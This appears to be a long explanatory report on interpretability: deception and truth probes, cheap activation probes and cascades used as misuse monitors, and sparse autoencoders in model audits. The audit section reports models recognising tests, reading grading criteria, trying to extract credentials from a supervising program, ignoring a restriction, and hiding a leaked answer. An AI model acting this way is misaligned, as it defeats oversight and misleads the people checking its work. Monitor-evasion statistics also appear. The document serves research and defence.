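Prompts can also change what a model treats as true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini kept insisting that it was Qwen under ordinary questioning, but prompts that assigned it implausible characters did not have the same effect. The researchers think the prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case its answer was wrong but not a lie. A probe that reported no deception would then be correct, but it would be marked wrong under the usual labels.

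Researchers can label deception more clearly when a model writes out a plan to deceive in its reasoning. But a probe tested only on such cases might just be detecting the written plan, and probes are most useful when there isn't one. Von Klinski and colleagues use a practical definition, counting any answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. This makes sense for protecting users, who receive the same false information whatever the reason for it, but it does not distinguish a scheming model from one that is playing a role.

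### What came from ELK and what it leaves unsolved

The connection to ELK is clearest in the earlier papers. Farquhar and colleagues cite the ELK report to explain why a model's hidden knowledge would be useful, and Mallen and colleagues also cite it. Burns and colleagues thank Christiano for discussing the long-term effects of their work, and they describe ELK as a worst-case, theoretical version of a problem that they approach empirically.

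Later research on deception probes is less closely tied to the ELK report. Von Klinski and colleagues do not cite it, and trace their subject to Burns and colleagues and to other studies of how models represent true and false statements, including a 2023 study by Azaria and Mitchell. Truth probes would probably have appeared at about the same time without ELK, since probes already existed and many researchers wanted more truthful models. The program's more distinctive contribution is the kind of test Mallen and colleagues used, in which researchers train a probe on cases people can check, then see whether it works on harder questions that the model answers wrongly.

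No experiment has yet tested the fourth row of the vault table. Researchers need an answer key to score a probe, so they use questions whose answers people already know. On those questions, the truth and what a well-informed person would believe are the same. Even the training data of von Klinski and colleagues separates truth only from obedience, not from human belief. A probe could pass every test so far and still be a human simulator. It might also find nothing useful in a model whose concepts differ greatly from human ones. ARC went on to look for a solution in more theoretical work.

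FAR.AI suggests a use for probes that comes close to ELK's original goal. Overseers would ask a model whether it had answered as the user would want if the user knew everything relevant. They would then write "yes" as the model's reply and use a probe to check whether that reply was a lie. The probe would have to work on words the model did not choose itself, and FAR.AI considers it an open question whether such probes are practical.

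## Probes as monitors in deployed systems

By early 2026, Google and Anthropic were both using probes on models they offer to the public. The companies use these probes to detect users seeking help with something dangerous, such as a cyberattack, not to check whether the model is lying.

### Why probes are cheap

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this training is not fully reliable, so companies add monitors, usually a second language model that reads the conversation. Anthropic reports that the monitors it described in 2025 increased the computation needed to run its models by 23.7%. A monitor as large as the model it monitors could double the computation.

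A probe adds little computation because it reads activations that the model already computes to produce an answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, give the example of a linear probe that reads 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. With one multiplication and one addition per activation, it needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

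Anthropic tested probes as monitors offline in 2025. For *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes on about 70,000 AI-written prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. The better probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model. Using a probe to choose which prompts a much larger classifier should process took less than a tenth of the computation of running that classifier on every prompt, with little loss of accuracy. However, the attacks in the test data came from people trying to defeat other safeguards, so the study did not show how well probes would withstand attacks aimed at them.

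### Short requests in long inputs

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks among prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such requests resemble ordinary security work, such as a student asking how attackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach, or a developer looking for weaknesses in a program before somebody else finds them. Because nearly all real traffic is harmless, the team counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times worse than a missed attack.

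They trained the probes on 3,175 examples, almost all of them short, because including long ones made training 22 times as expensive. But Gemini accepts inputs of about a million tokens, and a harmful request may take up only a few lines. A standard probe gives each token a score $s_j$ and averages the scores over all $n$ tokens:

$$S_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j \qquad\qquad S_{\text{max}} = \max_j s_j$$

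Suppose a probe gives each token of a harmful request a score of 8 and every other token −1, and flags a prompt if the average score is above zero. A 10-token request in a 20-token prompt gives an average of 3.5, so the probe flags it. In a 1,000-token prompt, the same request gives an average of −0.91, so the probe misses it. Using the highest score instead of the average would catch the request in both prompts. But a single harmless token that happened to score 8 would also trigger a flag, and this is more likely in a longer prompt.

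A compromise is to average the scores over every run of 10 consecutive tokens and take the highest average. The harmful request still scores 8, but one stray token scoring 8 among nine at −1 gives only −0.1. Kramár and colleagues tested more elaborate probes, with several learned scoring rules, but the results followed this pattern.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long inputs flagged |
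|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average, with learned weights | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Moving average, highest value | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest-scoring token | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest average over 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Anthropic's researchers had proposed the moving average as a remedy in 2025. Kramár and colleagues chose the 10-token version for further experiments. They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve them, to try about 2,500 probe designs. The two designs they selected also relied on the highest-scoring tokens.

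On short attacks, the chosen probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash each missed 8.6%. The probe flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions, compared with 14.1% for Gemini, but it also flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, compared with Gemini's 0.3%. The last difference matters most in practice, since it means about 7,000 false alarms per million ordinary prompts instead of 3,000.

### Consulting a language model only when needed

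A cascade can reduce a probe's errors without making a language model read every request. In the version that Kramár and colleagues tested, the probe has two thresholds. A request that scores below the lower one goes through, and one that scores above the upper one counts as an attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads and classifies only the requests in between.

When the cascade sent 8% of cases to Flash, it made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. Combining the probe and Flash can help because they make different mistakes. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can do better than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost.

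The cost of checking $N$ requests is

$$\text{cost} = N\,(c_{\text{probe}} + f \times c_{\text{model}})$$

where $c_{\text{probe}}$ and $c_{\text{model}}$ are the costs of one check by the probe and by the language model, and $f$ is the share of requests that the language model reads. Suppose one check by the language model costs a tenth of a cent and one by the probe costs a ten-thousandth of that, in line with the cost ratio in the Gemini experiments. For a million requests of equal length, the costs are as follows:

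| Requests the language model reads | Total cost | Compared with using it throughout |
|---|---|---|
| All, with no probe | $1,000 | Same |
| 8% | $80.10 | About 1/12 |
| 3% | $30.10 | About 1/33 |
| 2% | $20.10 | About 1/50 |
| None | $0.10 | 1/10,000 |

Consulting the language model in 8% of cases costs about a twelfth as much as using it throughout, rather than a fiftieth. Elsewhere, Kramár and colleagues put the share for the same setting at about 3%, without reconciling the two figures. The saving would be larger if the uncertain requests were mostly short. The probe itself costs only ten cents, so any further savings must come from consulting the language model less often.

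### Anthropic's version

The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses a probe to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It monitors both the user's request and the model's answer, and updates the probe's score after every token so that it can stop an answer partway through. If the score passes a threshold, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained as a classifier for this task also scores the exchange. The final score gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier. The probe never blocks anything by itself, which is useful because it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did.

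Scoring every token makes training harder, because the training labels apply to whole exchanges. Two exchanges may open with the same harmless question, after which only one becomes dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the error at each token $t$ a weight of

$$w_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

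where $z_t$ is the probe's score, averaged over the latest 16 tokens, before it becomes a probability. If a harmful exchange has scores of −4, −4 and 3 at three points, the last point gets 99.8% of the weight, so training barely penalizes the low scores at the start. In a harmless exchange, the highest score also gets the most weight, which strongly discourages false alarms.

From December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a shadow deployment, a trial on real traffic in which a system's decisions normally don't affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system marked 0.05% of queries for refusal. It used about one fortieth of the computing power that a Haiku-sized classifier would need to read all the traffic. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

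Anthropic's comparison of the 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for its 2025 system exaggerates what the probe contributed. In the 2026 comparison, the older design refused only 0.073% of queries, and a cascade with a small language model in place of the probe refused 0.036%. The clearer benefit is the saving in computing power, since the cascade with the probe used about an eighth as much as the one without.

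Testers found one serious vulnerability in the new system in about 198,000 attempts to defeat it, over more than 1,700 hours. They had found five in 569,000 attempts against the cascade without a probe, a rate that would yield one or two in 198,000. The new system takes much less compute to run, but it may be no more robust than the old one, and determined users can still evade monitors of this kind.

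### What companies have deployed

Anthropic has since put probes into live products. Fortune reported in February 2026 that Anthropic was introducing them with Claude Opus 4.6 to flag potential misuse in real time. In June, SC Media described Claude Fable 5's safeguards against cyber misuse, which screen the model's activations and pass flagged traffic to a classifier for a final decision. The safeguards block cybersecurity tasks or send them to a less powerful model. They also inconvenience legitimate users. In its September system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic said it had reduced false positives since Fable 5 launched but expected its classifiers to keep blocking some harmless requests.

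The findings of Kramár and colleagues informed the misuse probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. The error rates these researchers reported come from test datasets and do not show how well the deployed probes work.

There is less evidence that OpenAI uses probes. OpenAI researchers Henk Tillman and Dan Mossing published a study in 2025 on monitoring activations with task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders. Cunningham and colleagues describe OpenAI's safeguards as a cascade that starts with a lightweight filter for dangerous topics, but they do not call that filter a probe.

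| Company | Use of probes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Detecting cyber misuse of Gemini | Deployed |
| Anthropic | Detecting cyber misuse of Claude | Deployed |
| Anthropic | Screening prompts about biological weapons, 2025 | Tested offline |
| Anthropic | Cascade for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Shadow deployment for one month |
| OpenAI | Monitoring activations, Tillman and Mossing | Published research |

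Probes have thus reached the highest level of adoption, but only for detecting misuse. They are harder to use on AI agents, because one task may have many steps and a probe can raise a false alarm at each. If a probe wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 40% of harmless ten-step tasks.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes on a small agent that sometimes obeyed malicious instructions hidden in the material it read. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but with a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates of 19% to 20%. Thirty-eight cases are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely, but *AgentDecept* found a similar gap between a probe's AUROC and its usefulness as an alarm.

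### How much credit belongs to ELK

ELK contributed little to these monitors. Misuse probes are meant to detect harmful requests and answers, which experts can usually recognize and label, unlike the hidden facts in ELK. A probe that reproduces the experts' judgment is therefore good enough, whereas in ELK it would be a failure known as a human simulator. The company research also had a different stated aim, which was to stop misuse at an affordable cost.

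There is little evidence that these monitors came from ambitious alignment programs. The Gemini paper and both Anthropic papers trace probes to Alain and Bengio's 2016 work, and the Gemini paper does not cite the ELK report. The 2026 Anthropic paper cites Burns and colleagues' work on truth probes, but only as one of several sources on linear probes. Anthropic credits its own interpretability research. There are some personal connections. Bilal Chughtai worked on both the 2025 deception probes and the Gemini paper, and Vikrant Varma, who co-wrote the critique of contrast-consistent search, built software that the Gemini team used.

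Without ELK, misuse probes would probably have appeared at about the same time, or at most a few months later. Language-model monitors were expensive, so companies had a strong reason to look for something cheaper, and probes were already available. Cascades were even older. Viola and Jones had used one to detect objects in images in 2001.

Ambitious alignment programs still deserve some credit for encouraging researchers to study what they can learn from a model's activations but not from its answers. Anthropic's explanation of its probes is partly similar. It says that activations can mark a request as suspicious before the model begins to answer, so a probe may catch a harmful request that the model is about to fulfill.

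## Sparse autoencoders: a tool built to reverse-engineer neural networks

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a long list of patterns in a network's activations, and people then work out what each pattern means. A probe, by contrast, detects one thing that its designers chose in advance. Chris Olah and others in mechanistic interpretability wanted a list of patterns as a step toward reconstructing a network's algorithms in terms people can understand.

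### Superposition

In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah divided reverse-engineering into two steps, understanding every neuron and then understanding the parameters that connect them. A neuron computes one of a layer's activations. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) showed that both steps can work in parts of the image classifier InceptionV1. The researchers found neurons that detect curves at particular angles, and worked out from the parameters how the network builds these detectors from simpler ones. When they set the parameters by hand to do the same job, the copy behaved much like the original.

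Other neurons did not correspond to a single concept. One responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected neurons each respond to five concepts, the connection between them could involve any of 25 pairs of concepts. Olah and colleagues attributed such neurons to superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them.

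Suppose a layer has two neurons, but the network must represent three concepts: Arabic text, DNA sequences and legal language. It can assign them directions in the plane that are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for Arabic, (−0.5, 0.87) for DNA and (−0.5, −0.87) for law. To record several concepts at once, it adds their directions. A later layer can read a concept back by taking a weighted sum of the two neurons' values, as a linear probe does, with the concept's direction as the weights, and replacing a negative total with zero.

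| Concepts present | Activations | Arabic reading | DNA reading | Law reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Arabic and DNA | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network can recover a concept perfectly when it appears alone, but two concepts interfere and three cancel out. If each concept appears independently in 1% of texts, this hardly matters, because 99% of the texts that contain any of them contain only one. If each appeared in half of all texts, the network would do better to store two concepts properly and drop the third. Neither neuron has a clear meaning in this scheme. The first is positive for Arabic and negative for both DNA and law.

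In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observed this in tiny networks trained on artificial data. When five concepts were always present, a network with two dimensions stored only the two most important. It stored four when each concept was absent 80% of the time, and all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time. Real layers have far more room because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks, but superposition was consistent with the jumbled neurons researchers kept finding.

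They were mainly interested in safety. They wanted to list every concept in a network, because a complete list would be a significant step toward showing that the network has no mechanism for, say, deliberate deception. They saw two basic ways to get one: train networks that have no superposition, or find the directions in an ordinary network after training. Researchers could also combine the two.

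Training networks without superposition did not give each neuron a single meaning. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) forced networks to use very few neurons at a time, in some cases only one, and the neurons still had several meanings. They explained why with an example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common concepts, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires for one concept, the network predicts that concept's token perfectly but splits its prediction among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two concepts, the network always splits its prediction between two tokens and the loss is only ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favors a neuron with two meanings.

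### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a separate neural network that learns to describe a language model's activations using only a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers run the language model on a great deal of text, save the activations at one layer, and train the SAE on them. The language model itself does not change. For each token, the SAE works as follows:

1. The encoder compares the activations, $x$, with every entry in the dictionary, called a feature, and gives each feature a strength.
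2. These strengths form the sparse code, $z$. It is usually much longer than $x$, but nearly all of its numbers are zero.
3. The decoder multiplies the direction of each active feature by its strength and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, $\hat{x}$.

In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the formulas are

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

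$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the $W$s and $b$s are numbers the SAE learns. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the feature directions. The first part of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second part, the sparsity penalty, grows with the total strength of the features, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts.

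Suppose an SAE has learned the three directions from the earlier example, $\lambda$ is 0.4, and the activations are (2, 0.2). The encoder's readings are 2, −0.83 and −1.17. If $b_{\text{pre}}$ is zero and $b_{\text{enc}}$ subtracts 0.2 from each reading, the code is (1.8, 0, 0) and the decoder returns (1.8, 0). Two other codes would reproduce the activations more accurately but have a higher loss.

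| Code | Reconstruction | Squared error | Sparsity penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.12, 0.23, 0) | (2, 0.2) | 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| (1.8, 0, 0) | (1.8, 0) | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

Training thus favors one feature with a small error over two features with a perfect copy. Researchers hope that the simplest descriptions also match the concepts the model uses, but nothing in the loss requires this.

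The features come without names. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes interpreting a feature by finding the texts on which it is strongest, or by changing the activations along its direction and seeing how the model's output changes.

### Variants and the faults they repair

The last two rows of the table show a fault called shrinkage. The right strength for the Arabic feature is 2, but with the penalty, 1.8 scores better. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) removed the penalty. Their TopK version keeps the $k$ strongest features for each token and sets the rest to zero, so with $k = 1$ the best code in the example is (2, 0, 0). At the same level of sparsity, TopK reconstructed activations better than the standard design.

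JumpReLU sets readings below a threshold to zero and leaves the others as they are. In the example, the real reading stays at 2, whereas subtracting 0.2 from every reading removes the weak, probably spurious ones but also weakens the real one. JumpReLU also lets the number of active features vary from token to token, while TopK always uses exactly $k$, even if some tokens take more features to represent than others. However, the threshold is awkward to train, and researchers have to approximate its effect on the loss.

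*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) cites further designs, including BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. BatchTopK keeps the strongest features across a whole batch of tokens, so the number of active features can vary from token to token, whereas TopK fixes it. Matryoshka SAEs address a problem in large dictionaries, where a specific feature can displace a general one. For example, a feature for words that begin with S may not activate on "short" because another feature represents that word specifically. A Matryoshka SAE trains small dictionaries nested inside larger ones. The small dictionaries must reconstruct the activations without the larger ones' additional features, which keeps the general features useful.

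An ordinary SAE describes the activations at one point in the network but not the computation that produced them. A transcoder learns to predict a layer's output from its input through a sparse code. Researchers can then replace the layer with the transcoder and trace how features in one layer contribute to features in the next. This is closer to Olah's second step, understanding the connections.

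SAEs also produce too many results. They give a separate code for every token, so even a short conversation can yield thousands of active features, many of them about syntax. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an SAE trained on activations averaged over a whole turn of conversation. It was tested on a reply that wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. An ordinary SAE's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. An AI judge preferred the turn-averaged features 77% of the time as a description of a turn. However, they were worse for picking out the right turn from ten (74% accuracy compared with 95%), because they lose specific words.

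### From 512 neurons to GPT-4

| Work | Model | Features in the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2023 | Pythia, 70 million and 410 million parameters | 1,024 in the main comparison |
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | One-layer model with 512 neurons | 512 to 131,072 |
| Templeton and colleagues, 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Up to 34 million |
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4 | 16 million |

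Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, could train an SAE in under an hour on one graphics processor. To judge thousands of features, they had GPT-4 write a description of each from texts that activated it, then had GPT-3.5 use the description to predict the feature's strength on other texts. Each feature's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual strength. A feature for words beginning with W scored 0.55, while one that GPT-4 described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. On average, the features scored much higher than single neurons or the directions found by older statistical methods, but this advantage nearly disappeared in the model's last layer.

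The dictionaries also lost a significant amount of information. When the team replaced one layer's activations in the smaller model with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity (roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between) rose from 25 to 40.

Bricken and colleagues studied a much simpler model in more depth. They trained an SAE on 8 billion sets of activations, and one of its 4,096 features responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron responded similarly. Adam Jermyn, a member of the team, rated the interpretability of 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. A score above 8 meant quite interpretable, and the median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. As a control, the team trained an SAE on a copy of the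 model with shuffled parameters. It found mainly features that responded to single tokens or that nobody could interpret, which suggests that the interpretable features in the original came from what the model had learned, not just from patterns in the text.

Larger dictionaries split features into finer ones. A dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 had three, including one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues concluded that a model may have no single correct number of features. That complicates the original plan, because a complete list of features needs an endpoint.

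In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) moved from this toy model to a commercial one in eight months. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the team had trained the SAEs only on text. But only about 12 million of the 34 million features in the largest dictionary were ever active. Gao and colleagues also found inactive, or "dead", features, which reached 90% in some of their tests. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trained dead features. In their largest SAE, trained on 40 billion tokens, only 7% of features were dead.

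Their most useful contribution may be a more realistic measure of how much an SAE captures. Researchers often compare the damage from substituting the reconstruction with the damage from wiping out the activations. By that measure, the SAE for GPT-4 preserved 98.2% of the model's performance. But wiping out the activations ruins the model, so even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues therefore also expressed the damage in terms of training compute. With the reconstruction substituted, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The dictionary of 16 million features, many of which still mixed several meanings, was thus far from a full account of GPT-4. Larger models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same accuracy.

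### Shared tools

Few outside researchers could afford to train such dictionaries, so public releases did much to spread the method. Neel Nanda replicated the core results of Bricken and colleagues on an open model and published two trained SAEs, rough training code and a tutorial. Gao and colleagues released their code, a set of SAEs for the small model GPT-2, and a viewer for browsing features. Google DeepMind followed in 2024 with Gemma Scope, hundreds of JumpReLU SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models. It later released Gemma Scope 2, which covers Gemma 3 and adds transcoders. Neuronpedia, a public website, lets anyone look up a feature and see the texts that activate it. Researchers can train their own SAEs with open libraries such as SAELens.

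Running the language model to collect activations is now a large part of the work of training an SAE. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the interpretability company trained one on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. It needed activations for 3 billion tokens, or about 33 terabytes of compressed data. At 100 tokens per second, collecting them would have taken about a year. Goodfire modified SGLang, an open-source program for running large models efficiently, to copy activations to disk without slowing the model. The model only had to process existing text, which is much faster than generating it. Each machine with eight graphics processors then handled 14,000 tokens per second, and ten machines could finish in six hours.

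AI companies also keep private dictionaries. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) mention in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* that their team at OpenAI typically uses one with 2 million features.

### Earlier sources and the tests of descent

The mathematics is much older than the alignment program. Gao and colleagues trace it to signal processing, where Mallat and Zhang showed in 1993 how to describe a signal with a few entries from an oversized dictionary. In 1996, the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned the dictionary from the data instead of designing it by hand, while studying how the visual cortex might represent images. Other researchers were training sparse autoencoders by 2007, and Makhzani and Frey introduced the TopK version in 2013. The statistician Robert Tibshirani had already described the problem of shrinkage in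 1996.

Earlier researchers had also applied these methods to language. Bricken and colleagues cite several earlier projects that used sparse coding or SAEs to find meaningful directions in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. In 2021, Yun, Chen, Olshausen and LeCun applied dictionary learning to a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

Researchers have continued to use SAEs for purposes unrelated to safety. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes SAEs trained on numerical representations of astronomy and computer science abstracts. Doubling the number of features cut the reconstruction error by 8% to 9%. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cites work that uses SAEs to build search systems and select training data.

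SAEs for language models clearly pass the stated-aim test. Elhage and colleagues wanted to list all of a network's features for the sake of safety, and Cunningham and colleagues hoped their method would be a step toward guaranteeing that a model will not deceive people. The evidence for transmission is also strong. Olah worked on *Zoom In*, *Toy Models of Superposition* and both of Anthropic's SAE papers. The work of Cunningham and colleagues grew out of a 2022 report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, which responded to *Toy Models of Superposition*, and some of the team had funding from organizations concerned with AI risk. Hoagy Cunningham then joined Anthropic, where he helped write *Scaling Monosemanticity* and later worked on misuse probes. Gao and colleagues were on OpenAI's Superalignment team.

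Without the program, somebody would probably have trained small SAEs on language models at about the same time, since Yun and colleagues had already come close. But SAEs with millions of features might have come several years later, and a public collection like Gemma Scope later still. Bricken and colleagues warned that training an SAE for a large model might cost more than training the model itself, and there was no obvious commercial return. Anthropic and OpenAI paid for the first large SAEs because some of their researchers wanted to understand whole networks for safety reasons.

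## What sparse autoencoders are used for, and the retreat from full reverse-engineering

AI companies have mainly used SAEs to investigate why a model misbehaves, a much smaller job than listing everything a network represents. SAEs suit this job because researchers can look through the features without deciding in advance what to look for. But simpler tools have often done as well or better. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal.

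### OpenAI's search for the cause of emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples, such as the flawed code that Dubiński and colleagues used, makes it malicious on unrelated subjects. In 2025, OpenAI looked for the cause by running an SAE on GPT-4o's activations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2026) describes how the team compared the model before and after fine-tuning and picked out the features whose activity had increased most. The team then tested these features by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes. Another model graded the answers.

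Several of the features represented misaligned characters. The most influential, which the team called the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding its direction made a model more misaligned, and subtracting it reduced the misalignment. The team could also use the feature to predict whether a model would become misaligned. In a follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, OpenAI reported features with the opposite effect.

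Fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred good examples restored its behavior without the use of an SAE. This fix may be incomplete, since Dubiński and colleagues found that a cue in the prompt could bring back some misalignment even after training on 10,000 good examples.

Comparing two versions of a model has drawbacks. The features that change most are not necessarily the ones that cause the bad behavior, and there may be no well-behaved version to compare. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore worked with a single model that sometimes gave good answers and sometimes bad ones. For each feature, they estimated how much less likely a bad answer would be if the activations moved back to their average position along that feature's direction. Rerunning the model for each of 2 million features would cost too much, so they used an approximation:

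$$\delta = -g\,(r - \bar{r})$$

Here $r$ is the current position along the feature's direction, $\bar{r}$ is the average position, and $g$ is how fast the loss on the answer changes as $r$ increases. Suppose that for a bad answer $r$ is 2.5, $\bar{r}$ is 0.5 and $g$ is −0.3. Then $\delta$ is 0.6, so moving the feature back to its average would make that answer about 45% less likely. If $\delta$ is −0.2 for a good answer to the same prompt, the difference between the two values of $\delta$ is 0.8. The features with the largest average differences are the best candidates for steering. The estimate can be badly wrong if $g$ changes much between $\bar{r}$ and $r$.

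Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried this on 35 pairs of answers from a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information, and on 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have. In both cases, more of the top 100 features chosen this way could change the behavior than of the top 100 chosen by changes in activity.

The same feature ranked first in both cases. Steering toward it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsements by 40%. It was most active on heated political arguments, and a model steered toward it wrote aggressive, incendiary text. A grader might mark almost any incendiary answer as misaligned, so the feature may partly control the model's tone rather than a deeper tendency to do harm.

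### Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic examines its models' activations as part of its pre-release audits. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes an early case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 unexpectedly showed no misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing tests, because it had become better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action when it recognized one. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with being tested, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than simple steering in this case.

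SAEs had a larger role in the audit of Claude Mythos Preview. In the model's system card (April 2026), Anthropic describes using SAE features to monitor its reinforcement learning:

1. The team chose features for concepts such as reward hacking, deception, unsafe behavior and distress, using pairs of contrasting texts to find them.
2. At intervals, it sampled transcripts from training and recorded each feature's highest activation in each one.
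3. It flagged a transcript if that activation fell in the top 1% compared with a reference set.
4. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The team discarded groups in which the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, for example because the model was writing fiction about deception.
5. People read the most concerning transcripts that remained.

In one flagged transcript, the model searched the file system for how its task would be scored and found the grading criteria. A feature for strategic manipulation was active during the search. In another, the task involved deleting files, but a bug left the model without a tool to do so. It emptied the files instead, while a feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing was active. The solution was valid, so checking the result would not have revealed a problem. Anthropic worried that rewarding the model for ignoring a restriction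 it represented as moral could teach it to ignore other such restrictions.

An active feature shows that the model represents a concept, but not that the concept affects the model's behavior. Anthropic again used steering to test for this effect. In one session, a user asked the model to submit a signed code change, but the model did not have the credentials to sign it. When the user objected that the model had done so before, it searched for credentials and eventually tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active at several points.

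Subtracting this feature's direction made the model do the task by ordinary means. Adding a lot of it also reduced the search for credentials, because the model more often refused to continue. In some other situations, adding a moderate amount increased the bad behavior, while adding more reduced it again. Anthropic explains this by saying that such features represent both a forbidden action and disapproval of it. A feature's name is therefore a poor guide to the effect of adding it.

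Anthropic also took real coding sessions that had ended in a destructive action, such as deleting files without permission, and cut them off just before that point. The model then continued them many times under different kinds of steering. Steering toward calm or relaxed emotions made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering toward frustration, paranoia, or traits such as caution and perfectionism had the opposite effect. The steering directions that reliably had these effects came from comparing activations on contrasting texts, although Anthropic had also tested SAE features.

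The features were perhaps most informative in a session where the model had been told not to read certain database records, because they contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. The model submitted the answer without disclosing where it came from and widened its margin of error to avoid suspicion. However, a person could have caught this cover-up without an SAE by reading the model's written reasoning in the transcript.

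The audit's reported effect on the model was modest. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the monitoring had uncovered, but never used the features as a direct training signal. It could not clearly explain from the features why some kinds of misbehavior had increased during training, partly because the features' effects on behavior changed as training went on. In some cases, searching the training data for the relevant phrases and commands was more useful, because it turned up examples that had rewarded similar behavior. Anthropic believes that destructive actions are much rarer and less severe in the final version, but it analyzed earlier versions and does not attribute the improvement to SAEs.

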